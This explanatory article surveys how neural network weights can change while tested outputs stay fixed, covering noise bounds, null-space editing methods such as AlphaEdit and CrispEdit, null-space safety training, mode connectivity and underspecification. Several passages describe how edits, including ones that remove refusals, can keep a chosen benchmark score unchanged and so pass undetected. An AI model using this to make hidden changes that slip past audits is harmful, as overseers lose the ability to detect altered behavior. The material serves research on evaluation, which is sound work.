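Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the values Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-7B, the guaranteed score falls to 61 percent when r is 0.003. Changing a single weight by 0.003 makes a step of that length, while the random noise has a length of about 250. The guarantee is a lower limit, so most changes will do far less damage than it allows.

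### From one score to another

An unchanged score on one task is therefore weak evidence about performance on another. Removing flat directions did not change the model's computer science score but lowered its GSM8K score by a third. Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed refusals without hurting general knowledge. For random noise, the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the rankings of the versions agree across tasks. If the discordance were 0.9, the average correlation would be 0.1, and a version's rank on one task would typically explain only about 1 percent of the variation in its rank on another.

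These experiments don't measure what an evaluation would miss, however, because nobody chose the weight changes to keep any evaluation's records the same. Random noise almost always has some component along the fixed directions, and in most of these experiments the scores moved on every task. Two models can also get the same score with different answers, as the earlier audits of compressed models showed. A weight change that preserved every recorded probability on a mathematics test might affect coding much less than these results suggest, or just as much.

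The losses were also easy to test for. A single arithmetic test would have revealed the removal of flat directions, and a set of harmful requests would have revealed the loss of refusals. A change that someone has designed to pass the tests, including these two, is harder to rule out.

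## Can behavior be rewritten on purpose while the tested outputs stay the same?

Noise and ordinary fine-tuning change weights without regard to any test's records. Model editing, by contrast, alters a language model's weights directly to change its answer to a chosen question, such as which country a town is in, with the aim of leaving everything else as it was. Several editing methods do this by restricting the change to the null space of a single layer's inputs, which is far easier to compute than the null space of the whole network's Jacobian.

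### A layer with three inputs

A weight matrix W turns an input k, a list of d numbers, into the output Wk. Adding Δ to the matrix changes the output by Δk, so the output stays the same exactly when Δk = 0. If we want to preserve the outputs for a set of inputs that span r of the d dimensions, each row of Δ must be perpendicular to all of those inputs. This leaves d − r free directions per row, or a fraction 1 − r/d of the matrix's weight directions.

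For example, when d = 3, the matrix could have the single row W = (2, 1, 3). Its outputs on (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are 5 and 4, and we want to keep them while raising its output on (1, 1, 0) from 3 to 9. Here r is 2, so one third of the weight directions are free. The free direction is (1, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to both preserved inputs. Adding it to W once raises the third output by 2, so we add it three times and get W = (5, 4, 0). The first two outputs are still 5 and 4.

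Outputs on combinations of the preserved inputs also stay the same. For example, (1, 2, 3) gives 13 before and after the edit. But the edit may unintentionally change outputs on other inputs. The output on (0, 0, 1), for instance, drops from 3 to 0.

A step in a free direction can have any length, because a layer's outputs are linear in its own weights. If the edited layer gives the same outputs as before at every position of a preserved text, all later layers receive the same inputs as before, and the final probabilities don't change. Every free direction is therefore unseen on those texts. An unseen direction need not be free, because later layers may not depend on the part of this layer's output that it changes.

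### From continual learning to AlphaEdit

The idea comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget earlier ones. Adam-NSCL (2021) collects each layer's inputs on the earlier tasks and confines later weight updates to directions in which those inputs have almost no component. According to *LibContinual* (2025), this restriction also limits how much the network can still learn.

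The protection was imperfect from the start. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that Adam-NSCL reached an average accuracy of 75.0 percent on 100 classes of photographs split into ten tasks, compared with 70.8 percent for an older method that penalizes changes to important weights. Accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by about 3 points under both methods, and by about 7 points on a harder series of 25 tasks.

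Methods for editing language models mostly change the second weight matrix in a block of neurons, which they treat as a lookup table. The matrix's input at the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, is the key. Its output is the value, which leads the model to answer "Paris". ROME, from 2022, changes one fact at a time in one such matrix. Its successor MEMIT inserts thousands of facts across several layers. It minimizes the sum of its errors on the new facts and on a sample of facts to preserve, so fitting the new facts can change some of the old ones.

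Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the second error with a projection. Let K₀ be a table whose columns are the keys of the preserved facts. They compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, collect those with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a table Û, and form the projector:

P = ÛÛᵀ

For any change Δ, the projected change ΔP has no effect on the preserved keys, because PK₀ = 0. Now let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts, R the gaps between the desired values and the current ones, and Kₚ the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds. AlphaEdit adds this change to the matrix:

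R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The formula minimizes the sum of the squared error on the new facts, the squared disturbance to earlier edits, and the squared size of the change. The last term adds the identity matrix I to the formula and keeps the change small. In our example, R is 6 and there are no earlier edits, so the formula moves the output on (1, 1, 0) from 3 to about 6.4, short of the target of 9. A longer key would bring the output closer to 9.

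The preserved sample is 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. In Llama 3 8B, each key has 14,336 numbers, so 100,000 keys may well span every dimension and leave no exact null space. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. They don't report how many dimensions this leaves free, so the share 1 − r/d for their edits is unknown.

### What 2,000 edits changed

Fang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of facts. In CounterFact, the edits give the model false answers, for example that a municipality in Mexico is in Poland. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the original one. Control prompts are about neighboring subjects, such as the country that Guadalajara is in, and the correct answer should remain the more probable one. In the other collection, ZsRE, the control questions are about unrelated topics, such as the significance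 of the Sahara.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment with the published code. The table shows both sets of results, in percent, for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Score | Unedited | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: successful edits | 7.9 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| CounterFact: neighboring facts | 89.5 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
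| ZsRE: successful edits | 37.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| ZsRE: unrelated questions | 31.9 | 32.6 | 32.9 |

MEMIT did much worse on CounterFact, with 65.7 percent successful edits and 51.6 percent on neighboring facts. But AlphaEdit also lost more than 20 points on neighboring facts, while its score on unrelated questions didn't fall. A likely reason is that similar subjects have similar keys. An edit that makes the model place one Mexican town in Poland would then also shift its answer about Guadalajara partly toward Poland, but have little effect on a question about the Sahara. The unedited model also scored only 32 percent on the unrelated questions, so that score had less room to fall.

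The high success rates come partly from a lenient test. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) let the edited model write its answers freely and had another language model judge them. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 70 percent of the time when the prompt included a question-answering context and 48 percent of the time when it didn't.

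### Why facts change that nobody meant to change

The projector protects only keys in the span of its sample. A fact outside the sample can have a key that lies partly in the free directions, as (0, 0, 1) does in our example. When Fang and colleagues cut the sample to a tenth of its size, the score on neighboring facts fell from 67.9 to 56.1 percent, although 95 percent of the edits still succeeded. A larger sample protects more facts but leaves fewer free directions for edits.

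The cutoff allows errors even on sampled facts. Suppose we add (1, 1, 1.9) to the two preserved inputs in our example. The three inputs span all three dimensions, so no exact null space remains. But the smallest eigenvalue is only about 0.001, so a cutoff of 0.01 would still allow edits along its eigenvector. An edit in that direction that raises the output on (1, 1, 0) by 6 changes all three preserved outputs by about 0.1.

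Later layers can magnify such errors. When an edited layer's output changes on some text, every later layer receives different inputs, and attention carries the difference to other positions. AlphaEdit edits five consecutive layers of Llama 3 8B and keeps its projectors fixed throughout. A change in the first of these layers can therefore shift the keys in the next four away from those the projectors protect.

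The errors can also add up across batches of edits. If each batch pushed a preserved output by 0.1 in the same direction, 20 batches would move it by 2. Each new fact with an independent key also uses up a free dimension. When none are left, the matrix can fit further facts only by disturbing earlier edits.

### Up to 10,000 edits

Fang and colleagues reported that AlphaEdit kept a model's scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan found the same stability up to 3,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Llama 3 8B's scores on several tasks declined steadily beyond roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a reading test with yes/no questions.

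Suresh and Hariharan also used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B's score stayed steady until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of three weaker models. All the edits concerned facts, so the drop was a side effect. The combined score doesn't show whether the model began to answer unsafe requests, refused more harmless ones, or did both.

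The drop was even sharper on CounterFact, where Llama 3 8B scored 49.0 percent on edit success, 49.7 on rephrased prompts and 49.5 on neighboring facts after 5,000 edits. Each score is based on comparing the probabilities of two answers, so a model that ranked them at random would score about 50 on all three.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around this point, but their own results make this doubtful. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, the success rate fell from 99.8 percent at 2,000 edits to 48.3 percent at 5,000, then rose to 97.8 percent at 10,000. If the null space had filled up, the success rate should not have recovered with further edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or comes from a fault in the evaluation.

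They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores matched the original study. Part of the problem was probably an error in the code that generates text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently, for reasons that remain unresolved. If editing is responsible, the standard scores for edits and neighboring facts did not detect serious damage, because they compare the probabilities of given answers and don't test the text a model generates.

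The method doesn't work well on every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8 percent of the CounterFact edits succeeded, and the score on neighboring facts fell by only 4 points. In Phi-3 and Gemma-2, fewer than half succeeded, and ZsRE scores fell to almost zero. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause in Gemma-2 is an extra normalization step, which rescales a block's output before passing it on. The rescaling could explain why edits fail, but it wouldn't break the null-space guarantee, because normalizing an unchanged output gives an unchanged result.

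### Safety training in the null space

The same projector can restrict ordinary training. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used it to make models refuse harmful requests without losing general abilities. Their method, NSPO, builds on reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate classifier scores their safety, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

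Before each update, NSPO multiplies the gradient G for each weight matrix by a projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Niu and colleagues compute P from the layer inputs on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and treat eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero.

Projecting the safety gradient G onto the null space can't reverse the direction of the update. The inner product of G and the projected gradient GP equals the squared length of GÛ, so it is never negative. A small enough projected step therefore improves the safety objective, unless G has no component in the null space, in which case the weights don't move. The proof assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, which can move a projected update out of the null space.

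The training used 11,000 prompts, 40 percent of a public safety data set. The table shows results in percent. The first three rows give the share of harmful answers, so lower is better.

| Test | Llama 3 8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
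| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Instruction following (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

W-DOOR, a competing method, made Qwen2.5-7B about as safe on HarmBench but lowered its GSM8K score from 81.7 to 57.9 percent. When Niu and colleagues trained the models without the projection, safety improved strongly but general abilities declined. The usual remedy, a penalty for drifting from the original model, protected those abilities but weakened the safety gains.

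They conclude that preserving a larger sample protects general abilities better but makes the model somewhat less safe, as we would expect from a smaller null space. The evidence is mixed. When the sample for Qwen2.5-7B grew from 512 to 2,048 examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.56 to 1.21 percent on ALERT but fell from 0.19 percent to zero on AdvBench, another safety test. The GSM8K score barely changed.

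Niu and colleagues also don't report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, a likely side effect of the training. Mathematics and coding problems rarely sound dangerous, so a model could become overcautious and still keep its scores on them.

### Flat directions instead of unchanged layers

AlphaEdit and NSPO keep a layer's outputs the same even where changing them would not affect the rest of the network. If the matrix in our example had a second row whose output affected no later layer, every change to that row would be harmless, but the projector would still allow only a third of them.

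Ikram and colleagues' method, CrispEdit, uses the curvature of the loss instead. It approximates the curvature with K-FAC, as Merullo and colleagues did, which measures both how strongly a layer's inputs vary along a direction and how strongly the loss responds to the layer's outputs. AlphaEdit uses only the inputs. Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's exact null space for a layer always lies inside the null space of the curvature, which can be much larger.

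CrispEdit uses the curvature given by the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the product of the Jacobian's transpose, the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and the Jacobian. This matrix therefore measures how the outputs change, even if the model isn't at a minimum of its training loss. For each update, CrispEdit expresses the gradient in terms of K-FAC's directions, sets the high-curvature components to zero, and converts the rest back into weight changes, without having to store the full projector.

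Ikram and colleagues used each method to make 3,000 ZsRE edits to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. They estimated CrispEdit's curvature on Wikipedia text and scored the new answers with the stricter test described above. The table gives the results in percent.

| Test | Unedited | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, with context | 2.1 | 70.1 | 80.5 |
| New answer, without context | 2.9 | 48.1 | 57.4 |
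| MMLU | 69.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.3 | 47.7 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 45.5 | 76.0 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 58.0 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

AlphaEdit's losses here conflict with the stable scores Fang and colleagues reported at 3,000 edits, and both studies included MMLU. Ikram and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit needs a loose cutoff to take in so many edits, which makes its null space a poor approximation. Different settings or the different model version could also have contributed.

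On WikiBigEdit, a third collection of facts, AlphaEdit produced the new answer without context 74 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for CrispEdit. But the AlphaEdit model's scores on other tests again fell further, with GSM8K down to 58 percent.

CrispEdit preserved general abilities well even when the curvature was estimated from only 100 text samples. But this protection is weaker than that of an exact null space, because directions that are flat on average can still be steep for a few inputs.

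### Tests the editor did not choose

In the CrispEdit results, the model gave new answers to about 80 percent of the edited questions, but its MMLU score was 69.5 percent both before and after the edits. A tester could not have detected the edits from that score alone.

AlphaEdit's projector protected a sample of facts, and the score on unrelated ZsRE questions held steady, but the edited models did worse on arithmetic, instruction following and, after many more edits, refusals. An edit can change behavior that a chosen test does not measure, though other tests often reveal the side effects. Someone could use the same algebra to make a harmful change as easily as to correct a fact.

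The geometry helps explain both results. In our three-dimensional example, the edit changes the output on every input that isn't perpendicular to (1, 1, −1), so a random extra test input would almost certainly reveal the edit if the tester recorded exact outputs. In a layer with 14,336 inputs, a random input is nearly perpendicular to any one direction, so a single edited fact may barely affect other questions, while thousands of edits together affect many of them.

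Testers can't rely on such side effects, because better methods reduce them. In the comparison on ZsRE, AlphaEdit lowered the model's GSM8K score by 28 points, while CrispEdit installed more of the new answers without lowering that score.

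## Are equally good networks connected, and do they behave alike along the way?

Editing and random noise both start from a single trained network. A second network trained from different random starting weights usually scores about as well, but its weights are far from the first network's. Researchers call each well-trained set of weights a mode. Mode connectivity is the finding that a path of weights with low loss throughout can join two modes. A tester who tracked only the average loss along such a path would not notice the weights changing.

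### Straight lines and barriers

The simplest path between two networks is a straight line, on which each weight moves steadily from its value in one network to its value in the other. In the earlier network with two weights, whose output for positive inputs is w₁w₂x, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give the output x. Halfway between them, both weights are 1.25 and the output is about 1.56x. If x is the correct output, the loss is higher there than at either end, and researchers call this rise a barrier. A curved path that keeps w₁w₂ equal to 1 avoids the barrier because the output stays at x all the way.

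For the polynomial tested at 0 and 1, the earlier offsetting changes to b and c move the weights along a straight line. The tested outputs stay at 2 and 4 all along it, but f(2) rises from 8 to 108. So the presence or absence of a barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't prove whether they behave alike.

A barrier can also appear because two networks hold the same neurons in a different order. Earlier we swapped the two neurons of a ReLU network without changing its function. Averaging the weights from before and after the swap gives 8·ReLU(1.5x − 1.5), which outputs 48 at x = 5 instead of 38. Researchers therefore often match the neurons before drawing the line between the two networks, reordering one network's neurons so that each lines up with the most similar neuron in the other.

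According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026), low-loss straight lines between two networks are common when someone has matched the networks' neurons or when both networks branched off from the same partly trained network. For networks trained separately from the start, a low-loss path usually has to bend.

### Training a bend

In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found curved paths between two trained networks, A and B, by training the point where the path bends. They joined the networks with two straight segments that meet at a movable set of weights, which starts halfway between A and B. At each step, they picked a random point on the path, computed the loss of the network there, and shifted the bend to lower that loss, keeping A and B fixed. The same method can train a smooth curve.

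VGG-16, an image classifier, had a test error on CIFAR-10 of about 7 percent at both ends. The error reached 90 percent in the middle of the straight line, no better than guessing among ten classes, but never exceeded 7.3 percent on the bent path. The bent path was not unique, since two searches between the same endpoints put the bend at points 29.6 apart, while the endpoints were 50 apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found low-loss regions of several dimensions that join many separately trained networks.

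Felix Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths in 2018 with AutoNEB, a method that gradually bends a straight line until the loss along it is low.

In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) question how reliable both methods are. The code that Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed unless the user changes it, so two networks trained with the default seed start from the same weights and end up close together. When Tian and colleagues used Garipov's method to join two VGG-16 networks with different seeds, the training loss on the path exceeded 1.15, compared with at most 0.045 in the 2018 results. In four reruns of AutoNEB on a small classifier, the peak loss ranged from about 0.5 to 1.6, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network.

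The seed problem may not affect the 2018 results. Garipov and colleagues write that their endpoints had different random starting weights. They also ran the path experiments in TensorFlow, while the criticized script uses PyTorch.

### Moving a few layers at a time

Tian and colleagues propose moving from A to B layer by layer. In each round, their method shifts the chosen layers slightly toward B and rescales them so that their weights spread as widely as before. Without rescaling, averaging unrelated weights would shrink them toward zero. The method then trains the network briefly to bring the loss back down and rescales the layers again. It usually starts with the layers nearest the input and adds later layers in turn.

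On CIFAR-10, they joined at least ten pairs of networks for each of three architectures, one of them a small transformer, with paths on which the training loss stayed below 0.1. With extra tuning, they kept it below 0.006 on a path between two ResNet-18 image classifiers. A search took 21 to 45 hours on one GPU, depending on the architecture.

Yao and colleagues extended the method to a model that generates pictures of flowers and to NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions, joining one pair of networks for each. The highest training loss on their paths was 0.03 for the image generator and 0.09 for NanoCLIP, compared with 0.17 and 6.69 on AutoNEB's paths. NanoCLIP's training accuracy never fell below 95 percent on their path but fell to 5 percent on AutoNEB's.

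Two networks count as connected if the loss stays below a chosen threshold along some path between them. Any two networks are connected at a high enough threshold, and failing to find a path at a low one doesn't prove that none exists. These models are all small, so the results don't establish that two separately trained large language models would be connected.

### Behavior along a path

A path can have constant accuracy for an uninteresting reason. If we shrink all the weights of a ReLU network without normalization toward zero, and shrink the biases in later layers faster, all the class scores are multiplied by the same positive number, so the predicted labels don't change. We can do this to any two networks of the same shape and join their paths at zero. Every network on the joined path, except the one at zero, then predicts the same labels as one of the two endpoints. As Garipov and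 colleagues point out, accuracy therefore never falls below that of the worse endpoint, except at zero.

The networks on trained paths are more varied. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks from a path between two networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. The error was 21.0 percent, compared with 22.0 percent when they averaged only the two endpoints. Averaging more networks helps only if the networks make different mistakes.

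Another experiment continued training a nearly finished network while repeatedly raising and lowering the step size, and saved the weights each time the step size was smallest. Two of the saved networks disagreed on 14.6 percent of the test images, although each was about 78 percent accurate. Loss was low along the straight lines between the weights of consecutive saved networks.

Layer-wise paths keep the training loss low but not necessarily the test loss. Tian and colleagues found that the test loss on the ResNet-18 paths rose partway and came back down near the end. For the image generator, Yao and colleagues report a test loss that peaked at 0.15 and ended at about 0.04. They also generated 1,000 pictures with each of 41 networks on the path, using the same random numbers for each network. Quality was generally worse in the middle of the path than at the ends, by a standard measure that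 compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, even though the training loss was about the same.

### Networks that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) built networks that they knew to behave differently. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs in a position that depended on the class, for example one position for planes and another for cats. A network trained on these pictures learns to classify them by the box's position, while one trained on the original photographs does not use the box.

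One way to compare networks is to change one attribute of the input at a time, such as the position of the box or the photograph behind it. A network is invariant to a change if randomizing that attribute doesn't raise its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. This definition depends on which attributes are tested, so two networks that count as similar may still respond differently to an untested one.

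Curved paths with low loss connected the network that used the box to the one that ignored it, but straight paths between them did not keep the loss low, even after neuron matching. The two networks respond differently to the altered pictures, so behavior on those pictures must change along any path between them.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no low-loss straight line joins them, even after accounting for symmetries such as reordering neurons. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. They also note that a low-loss straight line can join mechanistically dissimilar networks, as the polynomial shows.

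They then tested whether fine-tuning on clean photographs, which have no box, makes a network stop using the box. With small or medium training steps, a straight line of low loss usually still connected the network to the original, and the network still relied on the box. With large steps, a barrier appeared and its behavior changed. A barrier also appeared after small steps if the box had matched the class perfectly in the original training data.

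The paper's fine-tuning method adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier on the straight line back to the original network, and the other makes the network's average internal response to each class the same with and without the box. The table gives the percent accuracy of networks first trained on data in which 60 percent of the photographs had the box, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean ones.

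| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning, small steps | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the class | 98.7 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 17.5 | 73.4 |
| Photograph replaced, box unchanged | 90.1 | 8.8 |

In the last row, the correct answer is the class the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10 percent. A tester with only clean photographs would slightly prefer the network that relies on the box.

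The result only weakly supports the conjecture, because the term that equalizes internal responses directly trains the network to ignore the box. The method also worked less well on photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy still fell from 65.0 percent with the box to 42.7 percent without it.

### Text classifiers in separate clusters

The cues in that experiment were artificial. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers between networks that nobody had trained to differ. They studied 100 classifiers made by fine-tuning the language model BERT on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other. The classifiers differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer.

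For each pair of classifiers, the researchers measured the loss along the straight line between them. They then found the most that the loss on any segment of that line rose above a steady change between the segment's ends. They used this rise, which they call the convexity gap, to sort the classifiers into two clusters, with small gaps inside each cluster and larger ones between them.

The clusters had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, 84.4 percent for the larger cluster and 83.9 percent for the smaller 12-member cluster. They differed much more on pairs that share words but not meaning, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The larger cluster got 30.1 percent of these right on average, and the smaller one got 9.6 percent. Both did worse than random guessing because their models tended to predict that one sentence implies the other whenever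 the words matched.

The clusters differed slightly but consistently in ordinary accuracy, so they might partly reflect overall quality. But classifiers in the smaller cluster tended to do better on another kind of misleading pair, in which one sentence is a grammatical part of the other. Reordering neurons to match them across networks probably wouldn't remove the barriers, since a search for a better order within each attention head found none.

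The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On a task of detecting duplicate questions, the clusters' average scores on misleading pairs were 0.436 and 0.424. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer, did better on the misleading MNLI pairs and showed no clear clusters.

Juneja and colleagues also connected classifiers from different clusters with a curved path along which MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Loss on the misleading pairs rose to a peak partway along the path. The low-loss region around the better classifiers therefore contains many classifiers that rely on word overlap, even though most fine-tuning runs produced the better kind.

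### Half of an addition table

Most tasks have too many inputs to test them all, but *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with only 9,409. A small transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 96 and gives the remainder after division by 97. The researchers trained pairs of networks on all the inputs and joined each pair with the layer-wise method. In ten repetitions, accuracy along the paths stayed at about 99.85 percent or higher. These networks behave alike because the loss covers every possible input.

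The low-loss region for half of the table is larger than the region for the whole table. When the network trained on a random half, it got all of those entries right after about 1,000 passes through the data, but it got the other half right only much later, a delay known as grokking. During the delay, its weights were in the low-loss region for the training half, but it failed on the other half.

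Networks that solve the whole table also have low loss on either half. The loss on an entry is never negative, so if the average loss over the whole table is L, the average over either half is at most about 2L. The low-loss region for the training half therefore contains both these networks and networks that fit only that half, and training determines which of the two we get.

The researchers then changed only how they divided the table, putting each entry (a, b) in the same half as its mirror image (b, a), which has the same answer. The halves still had 4,705 and 4,704 entries. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, accuracy on the half not used for training stayed low throughout training.

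A random half contains at least one entry from about 75 percent of the mirror pairs (counting an entry such as (3, 3) as its own pair). When both entries of a pair always go in the same half, the training half covers only 50 percent of the pairs. The table shows how coverage relates to generalization in the researchers' other splits.

| Split | Share of pairs covered | Full generalization |
|---|---|---|
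| 70 percent of mirror images kept together | 64.8 percent | No |
| 60 percent of mirror images kept together | 68.0 percent | Yes |
| Random 40 percent of the table for training | 63.7 percent | No |
| Random 45 percent of the table for training | 69.5 percent | Yes |

Whether the network generalized depended on which examples the training set included, as well as how many. A random 45 percent of the table was enough, but 50 percent was too little when mirror images stayed together.

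A harder test could explain part of the drop in accuracy, but not all of it. After a random split, about half of the held-out entries have a mirror image in the training set, so a network could answer them by learning only that order doesn't matter. After the mirrored split, none do. But the network trained on a random half eventually got nearly all held-out entries right, including those whose mirror image it had never seen.

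All ten runs used the same training settings, so networks trained with other settings might still generalize. The runs also don't establish the paper's broader claim that grokking comes from a mismatch between the low-loss regions of the two halves, because nobody measured those regions directly.

### Why a path says little about volume

These experiments show that low-loss regions extend across the long distances between separately trained networks and often join them, but not how much of the weight space the regions fill. Suppose a low-loss region is a tube of radius r around a path in a space of p dimensions. Its volume is proportional to the length of the path times r^(p−1). For a network with only 1,000 weights, doubling the length doubles the volume, while halving the radius divides it by more than 10³⁰⁰. We therefore learn almost nothing about the volume from knowing that a path exists,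 or even how long it is.

Tian and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to measure the volume exactly. Instead, they trained networks with many combinations of step size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and counted how often the networks generalized. These counts reflect where training tends to end up, which depends on the starting weights and the training method as well as on volume. Training may therefore not usually reach a region even if its volume is large.

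## How differently do networks with the same test score behave elsewhere?

Training a network once produces only one of the many networks that would have passed the same test. To measure how much its behavior depends on chance, researchers retrain it with different random seeds and compare the networks on inputs unlike the training data. A linear model shows why their answers can differ.

### Starting values that survive training

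In a linear model with more weights than data, gradient descent never changes part of the starting weights. Each step adds up the Jacobian's rows, multiplied by the errors on the corresponding examples. Every row is perpendicular to the null space, so no step has a component in it. Whatever the starting weights w₀ contain in the null space is still there at the end:

final weights = w* + Pw₀

Here w* is the smallest set of weights that fits the data, and P is the projector onto the null space. The polynomial trained earlier on f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 4 is an example. If b and c start at b₀ and c₀, training ends with:

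f(x) = 2 + x + x² + (b₀ − c₀)(x − x²)/2

The last term is zero at both training inputs, so no amount of further training will change it.

| Starting weights | f(0) | f(1) | f(0.5) | f(2) | f(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 2 | 4 | 2.75 | 8 | 112 |
| b = 3, others zero | 2 | 4 | 3.13 | 5 | −23 |
| c = 3, others zero | 2 | 4 | 2.38 | 11 | 247 |

If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation across runs is only 0.02 for f(0.5) but 6.4 for f(10). These figures are the local-ensemble scores from earlier multiplied by 0.1. A test on inputs between 0 and 1 would hardly distinguish the runs.

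Weight decay would slowly shrink the leftover part until all runs agreed on a value of f(2) close to 8, even though the data alone would not make them agree.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a simple neural network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second layer. In the limit of very large networks and data sets, two such networks with different first layers have the same error on ordinary inputs but compute very different functions. A small shift in the inputs, designed to raise one network's error, can triple that error while hardly affecting the other network.

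Data can also leave a model's behavior undetermined when the model has fewer parameters than there are data points. In the same study, D'Amour and colleagues fit an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first pair predicts that 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5 percent. In the study, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in fitting.

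### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks with similar scores on held-out data from the training source. To detect this, they train the same network several times, changing only the random seed or another arbitrary detail. They confirm that the ordinary test scores nearly agree, then run stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior. A stress test might score subgroups separately, use data from another source, or compare the network's outputs on an input and an altered version of it.

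They look for three signs of underspecification: stress-test scores that vary widely, an ordinary test score that does not predict them, and differences too systematic to be sampling noise.

The table gives the average accuracy of two image classifiers in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. BiT is a larger network that was pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, and its runs repeated only the fine-tuning.

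| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. The score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict performance on the corrupted images, though for BiT it correlated moderately with the ObjectNet score (0.47).

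Researchers tested ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data than on the standard test. The new camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample probably doesn't explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly accurate risk estimates for all four familiar camera types, but their accuracy differed clearly on the new one.

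The evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker. Its accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall, but the variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one type (p = 0.03).

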